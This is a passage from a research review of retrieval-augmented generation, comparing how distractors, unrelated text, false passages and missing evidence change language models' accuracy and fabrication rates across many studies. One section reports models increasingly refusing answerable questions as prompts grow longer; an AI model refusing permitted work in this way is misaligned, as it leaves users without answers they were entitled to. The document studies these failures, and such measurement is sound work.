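Average correctness falls more steeply as the noise share rises, dropping 3 points between 30% and 50%, 10 between 50% and 70%, and 17 between 70% and 90%. The researchers instead describe a critical threshold at 50%, beyond which correctness collapses. False passages may contribute a lot to the steepening. At a noise share of 50%, a typical prompt had five correct passages and one or two false ones. At 90%, it had one correct passage and about three false ones. At this ratio, false passages outnumber correct ones once the noise share passes about 76%, and a model that follows the majority will then answer incorrectly.

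When the researchers tested each kind of noise separately, the severe drop came at around 90% noise for every kind except the false statements. The 50% threshold is therefore specific to this mixture, and it differs from RGB's 80% and U-NIAH's cut-offs of 44% and 97%.

On questions that need more than one fact, some models' scores changed little until the noise share was high. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9% with no noise and 92.3% at 60% noise, then fell to 80.6% at 80%. But the noise in this part of the benchmark probably contained some evidence. When all the retrieved text was noise, all five models tested scored higher than they did with no retrieved text, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.2%, up from 25.1%. The instructions for writing the false passages were to change the meaning, but they didn't include the question, so the changed detail may often have been unrelated to the answer.

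### What is lost with a useful passage

When a distractor replaces a useful passage, the amount of evidence lost depends on what the remaining passages contain. Setiawan started with five useful passages, but they were copies of only one or two distinct passages. Replacing two of the five with distractors raised the noise share to 40% but left at least one copy of the evidence in the prompt. Exact matches among the questions the models answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. At the same noise share, the average in Caldas and de Souza's experiment had fallen by 14 points. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests distractors do less damage when the evidence stays in the prompt.

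Passages that repeat the same fact can still help if they come from different sources. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked questions about fictional events and supplied up to five documents, each enough to answer the question on its own. Adding exact copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers. Adding documents of other genres, such as a blog post alongside a news story, improved correctness by 17 to 47%.

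RGB's documents come from web searches, so swapping a relevant document for noise can remove a different account of the same event, which would have helped even though the answer is still in the prompt. The useful passages in Magic Mushroom are paraphrases of the same original text, so losing a few should matter less. However, repetition may matter more when false passages contradict the useful ones. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a claim swayed models choosing between conflicting claims.

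The loss should be greatest for questions with several parts. Chen and colleagues also tested two-part questions, such as who won the Super Bowl's most valuable player award in 2022 and in 2023. Average accuracy in English fell from 48% with no noise to 43% at a noise share of 20% and 32% at 40%. The researchers suggest that documents about one part act as noise for the other. But at 40% only three useful documents remain, so if each covers one part, at least one part has a single document or none. In Amamou and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-4o-mini fell only from 82% to 80% on these questions.

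*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* includes a small experiment that varied the numbers of useful and noisy passages separately, using the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. With no noisy passages, the exact-match score rose from 47% with one useful passage to 61% with five. With three useful passages, increasing the number of noisy ones from two to seven lowered the score from 51.4% to 41.8%, though this also made the prompt longer.

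Replacing two of five useful passages with noise lowered the score from 61% to 51.4%. Testing the three remaining useful passages alone would help separate the effects of missing support and added noise. The drop from five useful passages to three would measure the lost support, and the further drop after adding two noisy passages would measure the harm from the noise and the small increase in length.

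## When the documents do not contain the answer

When the search misses the answer, every passage in the prompt is noise, and a model that relies only on the documents should decline to answer. Models often answer anyway. In the largest study, the best model invented very few answers when the prompt was short, and most models invented more as it grew longer. In other tests, the rate of invented answers ranged from zero to 90%, depending partly on the kind of question and on whether the prompt included an instruction to decline.

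### Documents built from a database

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about business documents. Each question came with the full set of documents, which made up nearly all of the 172 billion tokens used in the tests.

The documents came from RIKER, a method that Roig (2025) introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. RIKER starts with the facts and generates documents from them, whereas test designers usually start with existing documents and pay people to work out which facts they contain. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and leases and links them, so that the agent who closed a lease is also the agent named in the sales report about it. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations with varied wording. No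 language model writes the text, and a program can mark the answers because the database holds every fact. RIKER can also produce new documents for each study, so models can't have memorized them.

Most of the questions have answers in the documents, but two kinds do not. One kind asks about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. The name is an unused one from the same list as the names in the documents, so it looks plausible, and the only correct response is "Unknown" or an equivalent. The other kind asks about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that a model answers as if the information were there.

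The models received whole documents, with no search step. When a question is about a company that isn't in the documents, the noise share is 100% at both 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, so it can't explain a change in the fabrication rate between those lengths. Longer prompts also contain more near matches, so length may not be the only cause. In the 2025 version of the test, prompts contained 10 leases at 32,000 tokens and 60 at 200,000.

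### Fabrication rates at three lengths

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. The table shows each model's lowest fabrication rate across the four temperatures. These are best cases, since a user wouldn't know a model's best temperature without running a similar test.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
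|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | 43.06% | 34.44% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35% | 28.33% | not tested |
| Average of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

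Z.ai's GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers at 32,000 tokens, 1.19%. The median model invented an answer to about one trap question in four. The published percentages fit a set of 126 trap questions asked eight times each, so GLM 4.5's rate would be 12 invented answers out of 1,008.

The lowest rate at each length rose from 1.19% to 3.19% and then to 10.25%, but the last increase partly reflects a change in which models were tested. Roig tested 35 models at the shortest length, 26 at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000, leaving out those that didn't support prompts that long. Five models stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and Qwen3 Next was the only one of them that also ran at 200,000. Roig couldn't test GLM 4.5 at 200,000 tokens because its context limit is too short.

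The averages in the last row avoid this problem because they cover the same 11 models at every length. They rise by 3 points between the first two lengths and by more than 12 between the last two. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for much of the second jump. Without them, the average rises much more steadily, from 26.3% to 29.8% to 34.8%.

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next invented answers to trap questions at the same rate at 32,000 tokens, so testing only at that length would have made them look equally safe. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented answers to more than two-thirds of the trap questions, and Qwen3 Next to about a tenth. The cause of GLM 4.6's sharp increase is unclear, but the earlier RIKER study found a similar pattern, with the model's rate rising from 10.2% to 22.9% and then to 78.6%.

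Qwen3 Next's steadiness is less certain. In the earlier study, its rate was 40.9% at 32,000 tokens and 9.6% at 128,000. Roig attributed the higher rate to the small sample, since only about 11 of the 110 questions at 32,000 tokens were traps. But a follow-up with four sets of 150 traps still gave 19.9%, nearly three times the later study's figure.

Seven of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens fabricated answers less often at the longer length. Roig notes that three of them, Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.2 1B, performed poorly overall. GLM 4.7 doesn't fit that description. Its fabrication rate fell from 16.27% to 10.42%, while its accuracy across all questions dropped by only three points. The rate then more than quadrupled at 200,000 tokens, so a low rate at one length is weak evidence of a low rate at a longer one.

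Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, though the company made none of the 35 models tested. The study ran around the end of 2025 and included no proprietary models.

### Why good readers still invented answers

RIKER also measures grounding, the share of questions a model answers correctly when a single document contains the answer. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same grounding scores (91.5% and 90.2%) but very different fabrication rates (3.4% and 49.5%).

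The two scores can differ this much because always answering doesn't lower a model's score on questions the documents can answer. Suppose a model reports the rent from whichever lease best matches the question. It will be right about Holden Foods, which has a lease, but if asked about Halden Foods, which has none, it will give Holden's rent under the wrong name. To decline, the model has to detect that the best match isn't good enough and then say so instead of answering.

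The ability to answer from the documents and the ability to decline when they lack the answer are partly related. All ten models with fabrication rates below 20% had grounding scores of at least 91%. But Llama 4 Maverick scored 96.7% on grounding, about as high as the best of these models, and still invented answers to 28% of the trap questions.

Roig concludes that models learn to resist fabrication through specific training, because fabrication rates depended more on a model's family than on its size. That is plausible, but the study compared only the models' answers, not their training.

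Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. Roig compared 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them.

### Other tests of length

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found no fabrication at any length tested in 5,760 answers from five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents described 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and each of these answers responded to a question about a detail the text never gave. Two of the models read up to 512,000 tokens, and the other three read up to 128,000.

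A model that refuses everything would get the same perfect result, as Eliav points out. Such refusals can't explain the result at 64,000 tokens and below, because the models also answered 98 to 100% of the questions about facts in the text. They may partly explain it at greater lengths. Eliav also asked the models to confirm false statements, such as a wrong diameter for a star whose true diameter was in the text. With more text, the models needlessly refused to answer more of these questions, rather than inventing answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 0% at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000.

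*Not All Needles Are Found* tested models on condensed versions of Balzac's novels with new facts inserted, and some questions were about things the text didn't mention. Averaged over all input lengths, four models invented answers to between 13% and 26% of those questions. At each model's maximum length, which ranged from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, the rates were 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher.

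Length alone therefore has no fixed effect on fabrication. Most of Roig's models got worse, a few of them drastically, while Eliav's invented nothing. The questions may explain part of the difference. Eliav asked for missing details about things in the text, whereas many of Roig's trap questions were about people and companies the text never mentioned. Some RIKER questions also require a number as the whole answer, which may make models less likely to decline.

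### What makes a context sufficient

Roig's trap questions have no answer anywhere in the documents. Search results are often less clear-cut, because they may contain part of the answer or ambiguous information. To cover these cases, Joren and colleagues proposed that a question has "sufficient context" if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory context is insufficient.

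In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the passage sufficient, even without the word "France", because no train runs from Texas to France.

The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a system can apply it to a live question. False text can also be sufficient under this definition, such as the passage stating that Marlow Street traders need a fire certificate.

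To apply the definition to thousands of cases, the researchers needed an automatic rater. They had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts, many of which mentioned the right person or place without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, though with only 115 cases its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the example, it agreed 87% of the time, and a simple check for whether the known correct answer appeared in the text agreed 81% of the time.

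The researchers then applied the rater to three standard question collections, with up to 6,000 tokens of text for each question. The text was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages. It was sufficient for only 44.6% of those in MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, even though the passages are a fixed part of the collection. Some wrong answers on such tests therefore come from missing information rather than from misreading the text.

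### Answers with and without sufficient context

The next table shows how three leading models from 2024 did on the 115 human-labeled cases. The last column may include omissions.

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
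| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

When the context was insufficient, Gemini was about three times as likely to hallucinate and Claude about eleven times as likely, while GPT-4o's rate barely changed. Only 52 cases had insufficient context, so each accounts for about two percentage points, and GPT-4o's 15.4% represents eight answers. The table shows that the models still detected missing evidence at least half of the time, and that they still made errors when the evidence was supplied. In some of the wrong answers on the larger collections, the model failed to combine facts that were all present, and in others the source disagreed with the answer key.

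Joren and colleagues also found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident. But these figures include questions that the retrieved text did answer, which a model should answer, so they don't by themselves show that irrelevant text causes overconfidence.

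### Right answers from insufficient text

Without sufficient context, the leading models were right far more often on the three larger collections than on the 115 hard cases. The detailed results behind the 35 to 62% range mentioned earlier run from 33.3% for Claude on FreshQA to 61.4% for GPT-4o on MuSiQue.

The researchers believe memory explains most of these answers. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no retrieved text. But after the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer from memory, the models still got many of the remaining ones right, so the researchers looked for other causes.

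Some questions are easy to guess. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right about whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, or which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the text contains part of the answer and the model can supply the rest from its training. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model that learned about the series in training may be able to supply. A model may also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question.

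The remaining cases are labeling errors. The rater sometimes marked a sufficient context as insufficient, and the model that graded the answers sometimes accepted a wrong one.

A system that declines whenever its documents fall short would avoid the hallucinations caused by missing evidence, but it would also withhold answers that users would have found correct for a third or more of the questions it declined. Whether that is a loss depends on the purpose. Someone asking about a film would probably accept an answer from the model's memory, while a company checking a contract would not.

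*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested models on passages that had been cut short, and most models appropriately declined to answer. But when a question was ambiguous and general knowledge could answer it, they often hallucinated, which shows the risk of letting models use memory to supply what the documents lack.

### Newer models and facts that nobody could remember

The models that Joren and colleagues tested are now about two years old. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a more recent test that also keeps models from answering from memory, by asking about things that didn't exist when they were trained. It used a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, which gains new items every few months. The search could reach only pages from before April 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features that the wiki documented later. For those questions, neither the retrieved text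 nor, for most models, the training data could contain the answer.

One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4. The retrieved pages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B answered that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item in the game and would provide no points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no retrieved text, answered 8 points.

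The researchers count only the first kind of reply as a correct abstention. They call the second a premise denial, because the model rejects something in the question that it can't check. A premise denial is also a hallucination as defined here, since a list of four kinds of armor doesn't rule out a fifth. It could do more harm than a refusal, because a user may believe it and stop looking.

Across 27 models, some tested in two modes, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved chunks. Retrieval therefore increased abstention, apparently contrary to the earlier finding, but the two studies measured different things. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions without an available answer, so their rate isn't affected by answers that retrieval made possible. The 56.4% is close to the 2024 models' rate on the 115 hard cases. The questions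 are too different for this comparison to measure progress, but recognizing missing evidence clearly remains difficult.

Retrieving more text undid part of the gain. When models could ask for up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than one point. Retrieving ten chunks instead of five also lowered the abstention rate in a test of 11 models. All the text retrieved for the unanswerable questions was noise, so additional chunks could only add more. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer.

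A model that searches repeatedly can still decline most questions when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three collections and let a model search repeatedly. With a search that combined keywords and embeddings, the model declined 76.7% of the questions, hallucinated on 12.8%, and answered the remaining tenth or so correctly. When it had to search for exact combinations of words, it declined 82.8% and hallucinated on 8.3%. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that an exact search can return nothing, which clearly signals that the evidence is missing, whereas a similarity search nearly always returns something related.

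### Partial answers and the instruction to decline

Joren and colleagues label a context as either sufficient or insufficient, so text that answers two parts of a three-part question is labelled insufficient. A good reply would answer those two parts and decline the third. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with 30 cases about subjects such as visas and university admission. In one case, the supplied text includes the facts that a visa holder has paid a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment covers. The text does not establish that healthcare is free for the whole family, although that is an easy conclusion to draw.

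When the prompt only labeled the text "reference material", Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts of questions that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, and the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. With the instruction, Llama declined only 7% of the parts it could have answered, and Haiku declined none. This is a pilot study with two models and cases written by one person, but the drop is too large to be due to chance in the sample.

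Instructions don't always work this well, as the low refusal rates on RGB showed. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, adding "Don't make it up" and a set phrase for missing information cut ChatGPT-5-mini's invention rate from 25.9% to 10.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate stayed at about 17%. The new wording may have had less effect because the original prompt already told models not to add assumptions. It also lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy on facts that were in the text, from 89% to 72% at the model's maximum length.

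Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate was 0% in Eliav's test, about 17% in the Balzac test, and either 71% or 0% in Mohammadi's, depending on one instruction. A model's fabrication rate therefore means little without the questions and prompt used to measure it.

Models given the instruction rarely added new facts, but they sometimes overstated what the text said. One passage said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model asked whether bots were allowed answered with a flat "no". Another passage said that most programs require a test score of 6.5, and a model gave 6.5 as the required score. These are hallucinations about questions that the documents do cover, and graders often miss them. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the grader, found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to the covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found them in 17% and 19% of the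 same answers.

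## Misleading passages compared with unrelated ones

The noise share counts every irrelevant passage equally, but some do far more harm than others. In one experiment, a single strong distractor alongside the passage with the answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points, while in another, fourteen unrelated passages lowered it by less than three. An early study found that unrelated text could improve answers, though later work attributed most of that gain to how the researchers had run the models.

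### When random passages seemed to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google. Each model received the Wikipedia passage with the answer and up to 18 other passages. These other passages were either distractors, meaning the top search results that lacked the answer, or random passages from a collection of 21 million.

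One question was who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. The right passage says that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. With two distractors about Solo and the ship, Llama 2 7B answered "Han Solo". When the distractors were replaced with random passages about a novelist and the Android operating system, it answered correctly. But the paper also shows that the model answered incorrectly when given only the right passage, so adding random text apparently corrected a mistake that occurred even without distractors.

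The table shows Llama 2's accuracy, which counts all errors, including refusals. Within each row, the noise share is the same.

| Passages added | Distractors, right passage last | Random, right passage last | Distractors, right passage first | Random, right passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% | 27.5% | 31.1% |
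| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% | 25.8% | 35.3% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% | 23.5% | 34.7% |

Distractors hurt performance more than random text did in every comparison. Random text helped Llama 2 only when the right passage came last, just before the question, and even then the first random passage lowered its score by eight points. Among the other three models, random text helped MPT 7B in most arrangements but did not help Falcon 7B in any.

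The paper's best-known figure, a 35% relative improvement, comes from a different test, in which the prompt contained ordinary search results that might not include the answer. Adding fifteen random passages to four search results raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped, so the added text is unlikely to have worked by supplying information.

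### How the prompt produced the gain

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated these experiments with two of the models and got nearly the same results. They then looked at the wrong answers. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, and the software cut off any answer longer than 15 tokens.

Under these settings, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the right passage alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. The increase is weak evidence that random passages help, because 73.6% of the model's outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank followed by a phrase from the instructions. Other models refused to answer even though the answer was in the prompt, or ran out of tokens before giving it. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that such failures were most common in short prompts, which made longer ones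 look better.

They then put the prompt in the models' chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option.

| Model | Original settings, right passage alone | Original settings, 14 random passages added | Revised settings, right passage alone | Revised settings, 14 random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
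| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised settings, fourteen random passages lowered every model's score, but by no more than 2.6 points. Results were less consistent with a differently worded prompt that let the models say they were unsure. Adding the random passages then raised Qwen2.5's score by two points and lowered Llama 2's by five.

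Removing the option to decline raises accuracy when the answer is always in the prompt, as it was in this experiment. It would probably also raise the fabrication rate when the answer is missing, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers didn't repeat the distractor tests with the revised settings, so the original prompt may have exaggerated the harm from distractors too.

### NoiserBench's harmful and beneficial noise

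In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted noise by its effect on accuracy. Their benchmark, NoiserBench, uses multiple-choice questions with one correct option, two false ones and "Uncertain". Given only the right passage, two models averaged about 86.5% accuracy. The next table shows how each kind of noise changed that average.

| Kind of noise | The paper's name | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
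|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Counterfactual | −41.0 points | −52.5 points |
| Distractors | Supportive | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Spelling errors | Orthographic | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Unrelated text | Semantic | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Links or code mixed into the text | Datatype | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Strings of random words | Illegal sentence | +3.3 | +1.7 |

Wu and colleagues classify the first three kinds as harmful and the last three as beneficial. They also classify a seventh kind, a false assumption in the question itself, as harmful.

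The harmful group combines very different effects, since false statements lower scores by 41 points or more and distractors lower them by less than three. The multiple-choice format probably widens this gap, because a false passage supports a wrong answer that is likely to be among the options, while a distractor may suggest a name or date that is not.

The benefits are small except in one suspicious case. On the RGB questions, adding strings of random words raised the average score of eight models by 7.5 points, but most of this gain came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven gained 2.4 points on average. A model that scores 29% when given the right passage may well be having trouble with the answer format, as Llama 3 did in the other study. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise leads to more standard answer formats. However, when they compared 100 pairs of answers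 per dataset by hand, the format was better with noise in 26 pairs and better without it in 23.

### A distraction score for each passage

In these studies a passage either is a distractor or isn't. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, instead gave each irrelevant passage a score between 0 and 1. They showed a model the question and that one passage, and told it to answer only from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer wasn't there. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is:

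DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

If the model has a 95% chance of declining to answer, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.05. The researchers read the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" directly from the model, so they didn't have to generate any answers.

This score measures the risk of an unsupported answer directly, whereas accuracy does not separate omissions, refusals and hallucinations. Before scoring, the researchers removed any passage that contained or implied the known answer, so the only correct response is to decline and any answer the model gives is unsupported. The score is in effect the rate at which the model fabricates an answer when given a single passage.

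The score has some weaknesses. A model that remembers the answer may give it regardless of what the passage says, which raises the score of every passage for that question, so the researchers use the scores mainly to compare passages for the same question. With Falcon3 3B, most passages scored near 1 because the model often failed to follow the instruction to decline. The formula counts only the set phrase as a refusal, so a refusal worded differently would count as an answer.

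The more distracting passages were largely the same across the seven models tested, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage, though an individual passage's score can differ widely between models.

### Four types of generated distractor

Some questions have no good distractors in the collection, especially if it is small. The researchers therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages of four types:

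| Type | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Facts about a closely related subject | The question asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage gives the birth date of his son Robert |
| Hypothetical | A different answer that applies in another situation | The question asks for the traditional fifth-anniversary gift, and the passage describes week-long hunting trips in ancient Rome |
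| Negation | A wrong answer, which the passage rejects | The passage calls it a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings |
| Modal statement | A wrong answer, which the passage presents as uncertain | The passage suggests that the builders of the Pyramids may have used an encircling embankment |

Modal statements were the most distracting of the four on average, and related-topic passages were the least. Unlike false statements, negations and modal statements mention the wrong answer without asserting it. A model that repeats that answer as fact has dropped the "may have" or the "misconception", so its answer is unsupported even though the words are in the prompt.

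One question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer in the right passage was *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage included the statement that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon3 3B answered with that film. The generated passage's distracting effect ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B to 1.00 for two of the 3B models.

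Real search results were often more distracting than the generated passages. Search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method supplied a more distracting one.

Small differences in wording can matter too. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (*Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the database company Chroma) asked models for the best writing advice that the narrator of a text got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. They added four similar sentences to the text. One was about advice from a professor, and another was about advice that the narrator no longer believed in. The other two, about the worst advice from the college classmate and the best advice from a high school classmate, appeared most often in hallucinated answers.

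### A distractor beside the right passage

The distracting effect describes a passage on its own. To test whether it also predicts errors when the right passage is present, Amiraz and colleagues paired that passage with either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a strong one (above 0.8). They tried both orders and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy with the right passage alone | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a strong distractor |
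|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The weak distractor lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average and the strong one by 9.4, although the noise share was 50% in both cases. These figures include all types of error, but the prompt in the published examples doesn't give the model the option to decline, so most of the additional errors were probably hallucinations.

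For example, one question asked when the anime *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The right passage gave April 2005. The strong distractor, which scored 1.00 with all seven models, mentioned newly dubbed episodes that began on the same channel on September 29, 2007. Given both passages, Llama 3.2 3B answered with the 2007 date. It answered correctly when the strong distractor was replaced with a weak one about negotiations with Asian broadcasters.

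Newer models showed a smaller gap between distractors and unrelated documents in a test by Luo and colleagues, who surrounded a source document with four others of similar total length. GPT-5 mini scored 76.3% with the source alone, 74.8% with documents taken from other questions and 70.7% with distractors. Grok 4.3 scored 70.7% with unrelated documents and 68.2% with distractors, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with distractors (72.6%) than with unrelated documents (71.1%). One point is about three questions, and only GPT-5 mini showed a clear gap. The researchers chose distractors by topic and not by their effect on a model, so some may have been weak.

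### Why better search returns stronger distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage near the top usually has the right names and the right kind of fact, like the 2007 date for *One Piece*, so the language model is also more likely to treat it as an answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that performance falls as distractors become more similar to the question.

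Reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. The reranker moves poor matches down, so any irrelevant passages left at the top were ranked highly by both the retriever and the reranker, and are more likely to mislead the language model.

Reranking can still improve answers, because it also moves useful passages up. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, gave Qwen2.5 7B the top five passages from several search methods. Adding a reranker raised accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% for keyword search, and from 68.0% to 68.5% for embedding search. With the passages in random order, the gain for embedding search was larger, from 68.4% to 71.0%.

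The same study found at least one strong distractor in the top ten embedding results for more than 60% of questions. Passages far down the list had scores close to zero. Raising k therefore increases the noise share quickly, but most of the distracting text is already in the prompt before k is raised.

It also explains why no arrangement of the passages did significantly better than a random order. Moving the best-ranked passages out of the middle of the prompt should help, but it moves the strongest distractors with them.

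These scores are hard to reconcile with Setiawan, whose models almost never answered from five distractors. Both studies used Qwen2.5 7B, so the model can't explain the difference. Setiawan's models had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining, which may have made declining easier. The distractors also came from a different search, and some of the high scores may come from refusals that didn't begin with "NO-RESPONSE".

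### The same noise share with different risks

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) describes each retrieved document as a draw from a mixture of relevant, distracting and random text, with weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ that add up to 1. The noise share is α₂ + α₃. Replacing random text with distractors changes the risk of hallucination even though the noise share stays the same.

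Suppose a trader asks what a stall at Marlow Street market costs, and none of the five retrieved chunks contains the price. In the first prompt, the chunks are about parking, a concert, recycling, street cleaning and local history, and each has a distracting effect of 0.02. The second prompt replaces the concert notice with a chunk about stall fees at Quay Road. That chunk has a distracting effect of 0.90, but the noise share is 100% in both prompts.

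If each chunk acted independently, the chance that at least one of them led to an unsupported answer would be:

- **First prompt:** 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%
- **Second prompt:** 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.10) = 90.8%

The model reads all five chunks together, so the real probabilities would differ, but measured results show the same pattern. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly when given the right passage followed by four weak distractors, but only 72.9% when a strong distractor replaced the last weak one. The model made about two-fifths more errors with the strong distractor, even though the noise share was 80% in both cases.

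A false statement can do much more damage. When Setiawan replaced one of the five distractors with a falsified copy of the right passage and kept the instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3%. In 63% of these answers they repeated the planted answer, which is wrong but supported by the prompt. Only 3% of the answers were correct. The remaining third or so, about 14% of all questions, were neither correct nor the planted answer, and most of these were probably hallucinations in the strict sense.

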